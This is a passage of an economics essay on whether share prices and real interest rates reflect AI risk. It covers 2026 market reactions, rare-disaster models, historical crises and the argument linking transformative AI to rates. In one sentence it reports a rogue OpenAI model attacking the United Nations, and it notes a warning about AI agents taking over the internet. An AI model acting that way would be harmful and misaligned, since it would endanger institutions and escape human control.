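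The European Union's AI Act became law so gradually that price changes on the day of the parliamentary vote reveal little about its expected cost. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Passage was already so close to certain before the vote that even a very costly law would have barely moved prices that day.

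### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI development. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk expressed support. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) described the calls as unexpected, which suggests that share prices did not already reflect them.

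On Monday the S&P 500 fell only 0.5%, and more of its shares rose than fell (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*), but the differences between industries were much larger. The chip and software figures below come from a Chinese news roundup (罗, 2026, *特朗普抨击Anthropic CEO，称AI发展不能“踩刹车”*), and those for the three technology giants are morning prices (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*). The last two columns give the direction in which prices should move after each kind of news.

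| Shares | Change on September 14 | If a slowdown became more likely | If AI attacks became more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.9% | Fall | Unclear |
| Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | +1.4% to almost +2% | Possibly rise | Unclear |
| ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday | +4% to +7.4% | Rise | Unclear |
| CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks | +13% to +14% | Unclear | Rise |

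Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown might help the companies that spend most on AI, because they could stop building data centers and keep earning money from the ones they had. Nvidia and other suppliers would lose sales. Another analyst, Dan Ives, argued that software companies could use the extra time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. These arguments fit the first three rows. The gains in cybersecurity shares fit the warning about AI attacks better than the proposed slowdown, so investors seem to have reacted to both.

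The formula gives a rough estimate of how much more likely investors thought a slowdown had become. If a real slowdown would halve the value of chipmakers, a 5.9% fall implies that its probability rose by about 12 percentage points. If it would reduce their value by only a fifth, the rise was about 30 points. Luria doubted that anyone was slowing down, because the laboratories had not announced a halt to training. President Trump opposed the idea.

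Other news that day was bad too. Oil was above $105 a barrel, the yield on ten-year government bonds briefly reached 5%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. But such news affects most companies, so it can't easily explain why chipmakers fell so much further than the rest of the market. SoftBank, the Japanese company that is a major investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7%. That fall is harder to interpret because Altman had also said that weekend that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to list its shares, which would delay SoftBank's chance to sell its stake on the stock market.

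### The sell-off of October and November 2026

The Nasdaq still reached a record on October 6, but AI shares then fell for several weeks. The largest drop came two days after the November 3 U.S. midterm elections, in which the Democrats won control of Congress.

| Date | News | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| November 4 | Election results | Dow Jones +3%, but many technology shares fell |
| November 5 | Worries about data centers, financing and returns on AI | S&P 500 −4.4%, Nasdaq −5.5%, Nvidia −9.3%, AMD −17.3% |
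| November 6 | Trump defended data centers | S&P 500 +0.3%, Nasdaq +1.1% |
| November 16 | Nvidia's results due the next day, a week after its chief executive resigned | S&P 500 −1.9%, Nasdaq −2.5%, Nvidia −4.1% |

The fall on November 5 was the largest in a day since April 2025. It took about $2.3 trillion off the value of the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The VIX, which uses option prices to measure how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move over the next month, rose more than 65%.

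Many reports blamed politics. Voters in ten states had considered 41 ballot measures on data centers and backed some form of restriction in all but one (Mollman, 2026, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*). Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had promised an immediate moratorium on new data centers. She was one of three newly elected Democratic governors who had promised to reexamine data center expansion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Democrat wins will slow data center construction*). UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the U.S. capacity they expected companies to add in 2028.

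The timing does not fit this explanation well. Investors knew the main results before trading began on November 4. That morning, Reuters' *AI data center stocks dip, renewables surge after Democrat sweep* (2026) reported falls of 2% to 4% in data-center operators' shares and said analysts doubted legislation could do much to stall construction. If the news was worth trillions of dollars, most of the fall should have come that day. Investors may have needed another day to study the state and local results, but no one has shown that they did.

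The size of the fall is also hard to explain with the UBS figure. Suppose one year's profit makes up 5% of Nvidia's value. Even if Nvidia lost 30% of that year's profit and never made it up, its shares should fall by only 1.5%, and a pause would delay many sales without ending them. The vote could explain a 9.3% fall only if investors expected the restrictions to last many years or spread far beyond the places that voted for them.

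Financing trouble is another possible explanation for the fall in tech stocks. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) describes how "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out computing power, had found it harder to raise money since interest rates rose in late summer. By November 5 both had lost at least half their value since the October record, mostly before that day. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. Investors also worried that AI companies would not earn enough to justify their spending. AMD fell almost twice as far as Nvidia, although both sell chips to data centers, so investors probably also had concerns about individual companies.

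These explanations can reinforce one another. A company with plenty of cash can wait a year for a building permit, but one that has borrowed heavily to buy chips may go bankrupt. The same political news would therefore have hurt the neoclouds more in November than when borrowing was cheap, so the $2.3 trillion can't be divided neatly into political and financial parts.

The pattern across companies does resemble the one in September. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost 2% to 4%, less than the S&P 500, while their suppliers lost much more. Luria's argument implies this pattern for anything that slows the building of data centers, whether a law, a shortage of credit or disappointment with AI.

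The next large fall had no obvious connection with regulation. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026) linked the November 16 losses to worries about Nvidia after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, and reported that traders considered another interest-rate rise nearly certain. The S&P 500 still finished slightly above its November 5 level. Politics probably contributed to the autumn sell-off, but share prices are not good evidence that it was the main cause.

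### Fear of rules and fear of AI

The campaigns against data centers were mostly about electricity, water, utility bills and the local environment, and U.S. export controls were about competition with China. People could support either without believing that AI might escape human control, so the price reactions provide almost no evidence about that risk.

News of an actual danger doesn't cleanly test whether markets price AI risk either. Shares fell on September 28, 2026, after what Dittman (2026) describes in *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* as an attack on the United Nations by a rogue OpenAI model, but investors were also worried about the war between the United States and Iran. Even without other bad news, an incident like this would make new rules more likely, and AI shares could fall for that reason alone.

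A rule that makes AI safer can still lower the price of AI companies' shares. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 if all goes well and nothing after an AI disaster. If investors think a disaster is 10% likely, they will pay $90. A new rule halves the chance of disaster but costs the company 8% of its profits, so the price falls to 0.95 × $92, or $87.40. If the rule cost only 4% of profits, the price would rise to $91.20. Safety improves by the same amount in both cases, so whether the price rises or falls depends on how much of the cost falls on shareholders. Some companies could also lose business because AI is safer. For example, a rule that made AI models worse at hacking would reduce demand for CrowdStrike's products.

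## How markets price wars, crashes and pandemics

A new law or an export ban takes money from some companies and leaves most people about as rich as before. A world war or a depression makes almost everyone poorer, so it also changes M, the weight investors give to money in each possible future. Economists have a simple model of how this should affect interest rates and share prices, and they can test it against the disasters of the past century.

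### The rare-disaster model

Between 1954 and 2004, shares in the G7 countries returned an average of 8.7% a year after inflation, while short-term government bills returned 1.7%. Economists call this gap of 7 percentage points the equity premium. It puzzled them because consumption in rich countries changes little from year to year, so shares did not seem risky enough to explain it. Rietz (1988), in *The equity risk premium*, suggested that investors feared something much worse than an ordinary bad year. Adding a small chance of a depression-like slump to the standard model produced both a high equity premium and a low safe interest rate.

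Many economists thought the model needed unrealistically large and frequent depressions. Barro (2006) responded in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* by counting the depressions that had actually occurred. In 35 countries over 100 years, output per person fell by at least 15% on 60 occasions, a frequency of 1.7% per country per year. The average fall was 29%. The United States lost 31% in the Great Depression, while Germany and Greece each lost 64% during the Second World War or just after it. However, 47 of the 60 falls belong to the two world wars and the Great Depression, so they are not independent observations.

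In the earlier example of the pricing equation, a 2% chance of a disaster that would halve everyone's consumption raised the price of a safe bond from 1.00 to 1.06 and lowered its return from 0% to −5.7%. The same risk raises share prices less, because companies also earn less in a disaster.

Suppose the share pays one unit in normal times and half a unit in the disaster, when M is 4. Its price is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 4 × 0.5 = 1.02. Its average payoff is 0.99, so its expected return is −2.9%. The disaster risk therefore lowers the safe interest rate by almost six percentage points and creates an equity premium of almost three points.

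Barro used the actual distribution of disasters and assumed that people are more averse to risk, with marginal utility inversely proportional to the fourth power of consumption. Halving consumption then multiplies M by 16, and a 64% fall multiplies it by about 60, so the few worst disasters have a very large effect on the results.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected return on shares | Expected return on bills | Equity premium | Price-earnings ratio |
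|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.8% | 12.7% | 0.2 points | 9.7 |
| 1.7% | 7.1% | 3.5% | 3.6 points | 19.6 |
| 2.5% | 4.4% | −0.7% | 5.2 points | 37.0 |

Each extra percentage point of disaster risk lowers the expected return on bills by 5.3 points. If companies have debts worth half their equity, which makes shares riskier, the premium in the middle row rises to 5.4 points, fairly close to the historical figure. But the fit depends heavily on how much people dislike risk. With the third power instead of the fourth, the premium without debt is only 1.6 points.

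The last column shows that, surprisingly, shares become more expensive as the danger grows. Frightened people want to save more, and in this model that effect outweighs their wish to avoid shares. Barro also kept the danger constant, so his model could not explain why share prices move so much in years without disasters. Later versions let it vary. Gabaix (2012), in *Variable Rare Disasters*, varies how badly each asset would do in a disaster, and Wachter (2013) varies the probability of one. With suitable assumptions about preferences and dividends, share prices then fall when the danger grows. The safe interest rate falls in both Barro's and Wachter's models, so it is a more dependable sign of fear than share prices.

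A government bond is safe only if the government survives and keeps inflation under control. By Barro's figures, shares lost an average of 15.3% a year in the Great Depression, while bills gained 7.5%. In the Second World War, shares lost 13.5% a year and bills lost 18%, mainly because of inflation. People who expect a war on their own territory may prefer gold to their government's debt.

Extinction risk, by contrast, raises the safe interest rate by about one percentage point for each extra percentage point of yearly risk. In Barro's calibration, an extra 0.2 points of yearly risk of a survivable disaster would cancel that increase. So if investors believed that AI had a 1% chance each year of killing everyone and a 0.2% chance of causing a survivable disaster on the scale of those Barro counted, the safe interest rate would hardly move.

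### The peso problem

From 1954 to 1976, Mexico kept its currency at 12.5 pesos to the dollar. In the early 1970s, peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits, which looked like a riskless profit while the exchange rate held. In 1976 the government let the peso fall, and it lost more than a third of its value within weeks. The extra interest had compensated depositors for that risk. Economists now use "peso problem" for any case where a price looks wrong because it reflects the risk of a disaster that has not yet happened.

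A country with a 1.7% chance of disaster each year has a 42% chance of avoiding one for 50 years. The best historical records also come from markets that survived, so they underrepresent disasters. Barro could find full data on share and bill returns for only 21 of the 60 disasters. In Barro's model, however, looking only at years without a disaster raises the equity premium by just 0.4 percentage points, so most of the premium comes from fear of disaster. Extinction is the extreme case, because every price record that anyone can study comes from a world in which it did not happen.

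A single crisis that surprises a market is weak evidence that its prices were wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. A better test is whether prices moved when relevant news came out, and whether the most exposed assets moved most. Judging whether the implied probabilities were right on average would require a long list of crises, including the ones that came to nothing. The economist William Nordhaus made a similar point about research on wars, which tends to study the ones that turned out to be enormous.

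### July 1914

A Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on June 28, 1914. Within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History?*, used weekly figures from *The Economist* to see when investors noticed the danger of war, which should have lowered bond prices and so raised yields.

| Government bond yield | June 26 | July 17 | July 24 | July 31 |
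|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33% | 3.29% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
| France | 3.59% | 3.62% | 3.69% | 3.64% |
| Russia | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% |
| Germany | 3.90% | 3.92% | 3.95% | 4.11% |
| Austria | 4.71% | 4.94% | 5.00% | 5.13% |

On July 24, the day after Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum, British and Russian yields were the same as before the assassination. The Vienna stock exchange closed on July 27, and London and New York closed on July 31. Only Austrian bonds had fallen much before the ultimatum. Their yield rose from 4.65% to 4.94% in the week to July 17, so their price fell by about 6%. Some investors may have expected a war between Austria and Serbia without expecting Russia, Germany, France and Britain to join it.

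Investors probably also underestimated the damage. British bonds lost about 6% in the last week of July 1914, but by 1920 their owners had lost 46% after inflation. If investors had foreseen that large a loss from war, the 6% fall would mean they thought war had become only about 13 percentage points more likely that week, even though Britain entered it four days later.

Ferguson argues that the First World War can't have been very probable beforehand, because London's well-informed financiers would have seen it coming. This assumes that markets price such risks well, which is the point in dispute. An earlier study, Ferguson (2006), found that political events affected London bond prices much less from 1881 to 1914 than from 1843 to 1880. Investors had seen crises over Morocco and the Balkans pass without a general war, and anyone who sold at each one would have regretted it. Some of the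 calm was justified, since *Financial Globalization and Emerging Market Bond Prices* attributes an important part of the fall in borrowing costs before the war to stronger economies and public finances. That does not explain why prices reacted so little to the news in July 1914. I would count the war as a risk that markets priced very late.

In the 1930s, by contrast, German bonds fell in London almost as soon as Hitler took power in 1933, French bonds began to slide in 1935, and shares in the arms maker Vickers rose fivefold between 1933 and 1936. Ferguson concludes that investors had learned from the First World War and priced in the Second at least a year ahead. Many moved money into American shares, which had done best after 1914, but British shares did better over the following decade.

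### The Cuban missile crisis

On the evening of October 22, 1962, President John F. Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba and that he would risk nuclear war to get the missiles removed. The next day American shares fell 2.63% and Treasury yields barely moved, according to *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?* (Finer, 2021). American shares had fallen 6.95% in one day that May for no clear reason. *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) found that Mexican shares rose the day after the speech, and that Canadian shares had 11 worse days between 1960 and 1965.

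Investors may have taken the danger seriously even though share prices fell only slightly. If a nuclear war would have halved share values, a 2.63% fall means that the price-implied probability of war rose by about five percentage points. If M would have been 4 after such a war, the true probability rose by only about 1.4 points. Kennedy later put the odds of war much higher, between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. But investors did not know that American forces had gone to their second-highest state of alert, and even Kennedy did not know that the Soviet troops in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons.

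Share prices would also have left out any war that investors did not expect to survive, because they would not be alive to own anything afterwards. In a 1963 Gallup poll, most Americans put their own chances of surviving a nuclear war at no better than even, though in another survey that year most thought that the country could recover. Burdekin and Siklos add that betting on a fall in prices might have been pointless, since a trader who was right could have died before collecting.

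Ferguson goes further, suggesting that nuclear war was so hard to imagine that investors sensibly carried on as usual. The economist Hélène Rey objected that people who expected the world to end should have spent their savings. Finer offers more direct evidence against Ferguson's view, which suggests that at least some investors considered which companies the bombs would hit. Larger cities were more likely targets, and shares in companies with headquarters in the ten largest urban areas fell 0.73 percentage points more than others on the day after the speech, after adjusting for industry and ordinary market risk. The gap was 0.99 points among the larger half of companies and shrank as the crisis ended. When Finer assigned companies to cities at random, gaps this large rarely appeared.

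It is harder to say whether share prices fell enough overall. From opinion polls and a list of Cold War crises, Finer estimated that people gave each crisis a 9% chance of ending in nuclear war. The small fall in share prices is consistent with that estimate only if marginal utility is inversely proportional to at most about the square of consumption, whereas Barro needed the fourth power. Investors may have underreacted, disliked risk less than economists usually assume, or been less worried than the people who answered the polls. Because the crisis ended without a war, its outcome doesn't show which explanation is right.

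### COVID-19

The 2020 pandemic is easier to judge because the disaster happened and left a daily record. In *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19*, Ramelli and Wagner (2020) divided the first months of the year into stages. From January 20, when Chinese officials confirmed that the virus was spreading between people, shares of American companies that traded heavily with China did worse than others. From February 24, after Italy had locked down several towns, shares of companies with large debts and little cash suffered most.

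Investors recognized early which companies a Chinese epidemic would hurt, but they were slow to price a global one. The S&P 500 reached a record on February 19, almost four weeks after China had sealed off the city of Wuhan. It then fell 34% by March 23. If investors in mid-February had seen even a 10% chance of such a fall, that should have lowered the index by about 3.4%. Unrelated good news could have offset a drop of that size, so the record alone doesn't prove that they ignored the risk.

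Bond prices suggest that some investors were worried. The ten-year Treasury yield fell from about 1.8% in mid-January to below 1.5% on February 21. The rare-disaster model predicts such a fall, but expectations of slower growth and lower central bank rates would also have caused one. Yields were also an unreliable signal when the danger was greatest. They rose for more than a week in March because investors were selling even Treasury bonds to raise cash.

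Markets were probably late here too, though by weeks rather than months. Earlier outbreaks such as SARS in 2003 had done little lasting damage to share prices, so it was reasonable in January to doubt that this one would. That doubt was much less reasonable by mid-February, when the virus had reached many countries. The fall in March is also an imprecise measure of the damage. The Federal Reserve announced on March 23 that it would buy corporate bonds, and the S&P 500 was back at a record by August. Prices in March may have been too low, or they may have been right given that nobody yet knew how much help was coming.

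### Crash options and expected rescues

Put options give a more direct price for a crash. Suppose a share index stands at 100. A one-month put that lets its owner sell at 80 costs $0.30, and one at 79 costs $0.27. Buying the first and selling the second costs $0.03 and pays $1 if the index ends the month at 79 or below. The price-implied probability of a crash that large is therefore about 3%. The true probability is lower if investors value money more after a crash than at other times.

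On October 19, 1987, the S&P 500 fell by more than 20%. Until then, traders had mostly priced options on the index as if its movements roughly followed a bell curve, with the same volatility for every option. At a volatility of 20% a year, the chance of a 20% fall within a month is about 1 in 16,000 under such a curve, and at 30% it is about 1 in 180. After the crash, traders began to use higher volatility for options that pay only after a large fall, and these have stayed relatively expensive since. Total consumption hardly changed in 1987, so the crash seems to have changed what investors thought was possible more than it changed the economy.

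Researchers can also use puts to test how much of the equity premium is a reward for disaster risk. An investor who owns shares and buys a new put each month, with a strike price 15% below the market, can't lose much more than 15% in any month. If fear of sudden crashes explained most of the premium, the cost of the puts should use up most of it. Finer reports that Welch (2016) found disaster risk made only a limited contribution to the premium. Backus and colleagues (2011) concluded from option prices that Barro had overestimated the chance of an extreme disaster in the United States.

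This limit applies only to sudden disasters. An index that falls 5% a month for a year loses 46%, yet one-month puts bought each month with a strike price 15% below the market would never pay out. The Great Depression took years to reach its worst point. A stock market crash also doesn't always come with a disaster for the whole economy. Barro later counted 195 stock market crashes in 25 countries, only 58 of which coincided with a depression, according to The American Prospect.

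Welch's test also assumes that the sellers of the puts would pay. Finer points out that a nuclear war might have destroyed New York and Chicago, where much of the financial industry was based. In the discussion of Ferguson's paper, the economist Lawrence Summers showed how much the risk of nonpayment can matter. In April 2008, ten-year insurance against a default by the U.S. government cost only about 0.15% a year. If a default would wipe out half the value of the bonds, and the insurance had a one-in-three chance of paying, that price implies a 9% chance of default over ten years.

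Government rescues can make crash insurance cheap for a different reason. Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016), in *Too-Systemic-to-Fail*, compared the cost of insuring American bank shares during the 2007 to 2009 financial crisis with a separate put on each bank and with a single put on an index of financial companies. The separate puts normally cost more in total, because they pay when one bank collapses even if the rest do well. During the crisis, this gap grew to four times its pre-crisis level, although it should have narrowed because banks tend to fall together in a general crisis.

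Kelly and his coauthors argue that investors expected the government to let individual banks fail but to step in before the whole industry collapsed. Suppose ten banks are each worth $10, and an investor can buy either put options that insure each bank's value below $5 or a single put that insures the group's value below $50. If one bank's shares become worthless, its own put pays $5 and the group put pays nothing. If all ten become worthless, the separate puts pay $50 in total, and so does the group put. A government promise to prevent the second outcome removes almost all the value of the group put but leaves much of the value of the separate ones. The gap between the prices of the two kinds of insurance tended to widen after announcements that made a rescue more likely, which supports this explanation over a general breakdown in options trading.

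Insurance against a collapse of the financial sector could therefore be cheap even when the danger was serious, because investors expected taxpayers to bear part of the loss. The same could happen with AI. If investors thought a government would rescue cloud companies after an AI system disabled much of the economy, puts on an index of those companies could stay cheap even as the danger grew. Comparing their prices with those of puts on the individual companies might show that investors expected a rescue, but only if the disaster would leave the government able to pay for one.

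## Why faster growth or likely extinction should raise real interest rates

Expecting human extinction should change what people do with their money, even though nobody could collect on insurance against it. Someone who thinks the world may end within ten years has less reason to save for retirement. So does someone who thinks AI will make everyone rich within ten years, because an extra dollar will matter less then than it does now. In both cases people save less and borrow more, which pushes up real interest rates.

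In a forum post in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using this effect to forecast AI. If investors expect transformative AI soon, whether they think it will go well or badly, long-term real interest rates should be high. The November 2023 draft of their paper dropped the post's model of how particular AI forecasts should affect rates, and added more theory and survey data from 89 countries. By December 2024 they had narrowed the title from asset pricing to real interest rates, as the abstract in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025) shows. They revised the paper again in 2026, but its central argument has not changed.

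### The formula

Suppose someone gives up one unit of consumption today and lends it for a year at the real interest rate r. The cost is u′(C₀), the marginal utility of consumption today. Next year the lender gets back 1 + r units, each worth u′(C₁), but only if humanity survives, which has probability s. The lender also multiplies next year's benefits by β, the allowance for impatience. Lending stops being worthwhile when the cost equals the expected benefit:

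u′(C₀) = β × s × (1 + r) × E[u′(C₁)]

E is the average over futures in which people survive. Chow and colleagues write δ instead of s and call it the probability of death, but their equation is correct only if δ is the probability of survival.

Economists usually assume that marginal utility is proportional to C^(−1/σ). The number σ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, measures how willing people are to let their consumption vary from year to year. If σ is small and people expect to be much richer later, only a very high interest rate will stop them from borrowing. If growth is certain, the equation becomes 1 + r = (1 + g)^(1/σ) / (β × s), and taking logarithms turns it into a sum. If growth instead follows a bell curve, bad years raise marginal utility by more than good years lower it, which makes saving more attractive and subtracts a term for uncertainty:

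r = ρ + h + g/σ − V/(2σ²)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | Real interest rate per year |
| ρ | Impatience, equal to −ln β |
| h | Extinction hazard, equal to −ln s |
| g | Average growth rate of consumption |
| σ | Elasticity of intertemporal substitution |
| V | Variance of consumption growth |

Without extinction or uncertainty, this is the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + g/σ. (The January 2023 post uses σ for the inverse of this number, so it has σg where the later draft has g/σ.)

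Chow and colleagues take ρ = 1% and σ = 1 as a simple starting point. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Estimates of σ vary widely, usually between 0.2 and 2. With 30% growth, the rate would be 16% if σ is 2 and 151% if it is 0.2. Both are far above the real rates in the post's data, which never exceeded 5%.

### What a 10% chance does

A rate of 31% requires investors to be sure of 30% growth. Most people who worry about AI are much less certain, so it is more useful to ask how much a modest probability of such growth would raise rates.

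Suppose investors see a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, with the same risk each year. The yearly hazard is −ln(0.9)/10, or about 1.05%, so the ten-year real rate rises by only about one percentage point. If they see the same 10% chance over thirty years, the thirty-year rate rises by 0.35 points. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years adds 6.9 points to the ten-year rate.

A 10% chance of extremely fast growth has almost the same effect as a 10% chance of extinction. Suppose annual growth will be 30% with probability 10% and 1% otherwise. After ten years of 30% growth, people would be 138 times richer, and with σ = 1 an extra dollar would be worth less than 1% of what it would be worth with 1% growth. A ten-year bond therefore loses nearly a tenth of its value, and the interest rate rises by about 1.04 points. Averaging the two growth rates, which gives 3.9%, would wrongly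 suggest a rise of 2.9 points.

This explains most of the results of the model in the 2023 post. Chow and colleagues assumed that the economy normally grows by 1.8% a year, and that transformative AI, once it arrives, has a 15% chance of killing everyone and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30%. They took the timing from forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compared trends in computing power with estimates of the computation done by a human brain. These forecasts gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, rising to 4% a year after 2036. The table shows how much different forecasts raise the thirty-year real rate in the model.

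| Investors' forecast of transformative AI | Increase in 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% chance by 2043 (Cotra) | 3 points |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 points |

Each increase is close to the average yearly chance that AI arrives. Whether the AI is misaligned makes little difference. Raising the probability of misalignment from 0% to 100% moves the thirty-year rate from 5.8% to 6.3%. The gap exists because a bond that matures in year 30 is worthless if everyone dies in year 29, but still valuable if well-behaved AI arrives that year, since the AI has little time to make people rich. A high real rate could therefore be a sign that investors expect either extinction or riches, but we could not tell which from the rate.

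### The conclusion in 2023

Real rates were low when Chow and colleagues wrote their post. The thirty-year American real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, after averaging 0.7% over the year. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond with a yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years, and that rates did not seem to imply an especially high chance of it even within 30 to 50 years. Anyone who bet against the market would gain nothing if everyone died before prices adjusted.

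The evidence against the shortest forecasts is strong. If markets had priced in a 50% chance of transformative AI arriving by 2027, real rates should have been around 16%, and no plausible error in the model could explain why actual rates were so much lower.

The argument is much weaker against moderate probabilities of transformative AI. Without any AI, the model predicts a thirty-year rate of 2.8%, which is 1.2 points above the actual rate. Chow and colleagues attribute this gap to things the model leaves out, such as precautionary saving, and argue that the predicted change is more informative than the level. But a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add only 1.1 points, which is less than the gap, so investors could have believed there was such a chance without anyone being able to tell from the yield.

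Changes in real interest rates can be hard to attribute to AI because other events also move them. The thirty-year real rate rose by two points during 2022, but Chow and colleagues thought that inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes than AI.

### Do real rates follow expected growth?

Earlier studies often found a weak or even negative relation between growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues blame poor measurement. Most researchers estimated real rates by subtracting an inflation forecast based on past inflation from nominal rates. In September 2023, American prices had risen 3.7% over the previous year, but professional forecasters expected a rise of only 2.7% over the next. Subtracting 3.7% instead of 2.7% would have understated the real rate by one percentage point.

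When a central bank raises rates, spending slows for a while, so high short-term rates can come with low growth. Over ten years or more, prices and wages have time to adjust, so the effect of expected growth on saving should be easier to see in long-term rates.

The 2023 post compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. But the ten-year periods overlap, so the graphs contain less evidence than their number of points suggests. The American data start in 1999, so by the end of 2022 they covered only two separate decades. Growth in the four countries also tends to move together. Their populations were all aging over this period, which could have lowered both growth and interest rates.

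The November 2023 draft has better data. It uses ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries from Consensus Economics, which surveys professional forecasters. Chow and colleagues compared the growth forecasts with two measures of the ten-year real rate. One came from inflation-linked bonds, which far fewer countries sell, and the other was the nominal rate minus forecast inflation. They adjusted both for the risk of government default, using the price of insurance against it.

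Each number below is the rise in the real rate, in percentage points, that accompanied a one-percentage-point rise in expected growth. All are statistically significant at the 5% level except 0.28, which is significant at the 10% level.

| Comparison | Linked bonds, GDP growth | Linked bonds, consumption growth | Nominal rate minus expected inflation, GDP growth | Nominal rate minus expected inflation, consumption growth |
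|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Change from one survey to the next | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Change over two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Change over five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Chow and colleagues trust estimates based on changes more than those based on levels, because errors in measuring a country's default risk partly cancel out when they compare the same country at two dates. The twelve estimates based on changes average 0.53. If this average equals 1/σ, then σ is about 1.9, and growth of 30% would imply a real rate of about 17%, rather than the 31% from the simple calculation. Investors who expected such growth would still push rates far above any in the data.

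But growth forecasts explain little of the movement in real rates, never more than 10% of the variation in the comparisons of changes. Chow and colleagues also left out cases where expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, because rates are hard to measure in volatile times. They report that the coefficients stay positive and mostly significant when those cases are included. Even so, these changes are much smaller than a jump from 2% growth to 30%, and the data don't show that the relation would stay the same for a jump that large.

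The regressions also don't prove that expected growth causes higher rates. A boom in the price of a country's exports could make forecasters more optimistic and also lead its central bank to raise rates. The draft's introduction mentions a better test, which would use new patents as good news about growth that is largely unrelated to other influences on interest rates. The section for that test contains only the words "In progress". The abstract of the December 2024 version still says that higher growth expectations cause higher rates. Andrews and Farboodi describe the 2026 version more cautiously, as finding that medium-term real rates are correlated with both expected and actual growth across countries.

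### Do people save less when they expect to die?

Nobody can run the same regressions for extinction, because there is no reliable record of how the risk has changed. Chow and colleagues found almost no research on how extinction risk affects interest rates. Instead, they looked for evidence that people save and invest less when they expect to die sooner.

The best evidence that people save and invest more when they expect to live longer comes from Malawi. When a new AIDS therapy reached some areas before others, people in areas where life expectancy rose saved more and spent more on education. In a separate experiment there, people who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in farming and livestock after researchers told them how long they could expect to live. In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, and each extra year of life expectancy raised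 years of schooling by about 3%.

Studies from richer countries suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But the disease also makes it harder to work, so college would be worth less to them even if the disease did not shorten their lives. In an American survey, people who were pessimistic about their own survival saved less, even after researchers adjusted for income, attitudes to risk and cognitive ability. But pessimists could differ from other people in ways the survey did not measure.

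Fear of extinction might reduce saving more than these studies suggest, because a dying parent can still save for their children, but nobody would inherit anything after extinction. The effect could also be smaller, because people may find extinction too remote to plan for, while a medical diagnosis is hard to ignore.

Fear of nuclear war is closer to the case of AI. The economist Joel Slemrod and several coauthors studied how it affected saving during the Cold War, using a 1990 survey of 431 Americans, changes in American saving over time, and a comparison of 19 rich countries. Chow and colleagues wrote in their January 2023 post that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less, but in the November draft they wrote that fear was associated with higher saving in the American studies and lower saving in the comparison of countries. The post is almost certainly right about the survey,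 because Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett titled their paper on it *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*.

Even if fear did reduce saving, it is unclear whether people expected to die or expected to survive but lose their savings when banks and houses burned. The second worry would not apply to a safe bond, which people want more of when they fear a disaster they would survive.

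These studies make it plausible that fear of extinction would reduce saving. They do not show by how much, and none measures an effect on interest rates.

### When faster growth would not raise rates

The January 2023 post said that the argument holds "under every mainstream economic model". The later draft goes through several families of models and finds the same basic relation in most of them. For example, people who can't insure themselves against losing their jobs save more as a precaution. In the simplest model of this, the extra saving lowers the real rate by a fixed amount, but an extra point of growth still raises it by just as much. Chow and colleagues accept some important exceptions, though. Others have since proposed more, including the model in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), in which rates fall even as growth accelerates.

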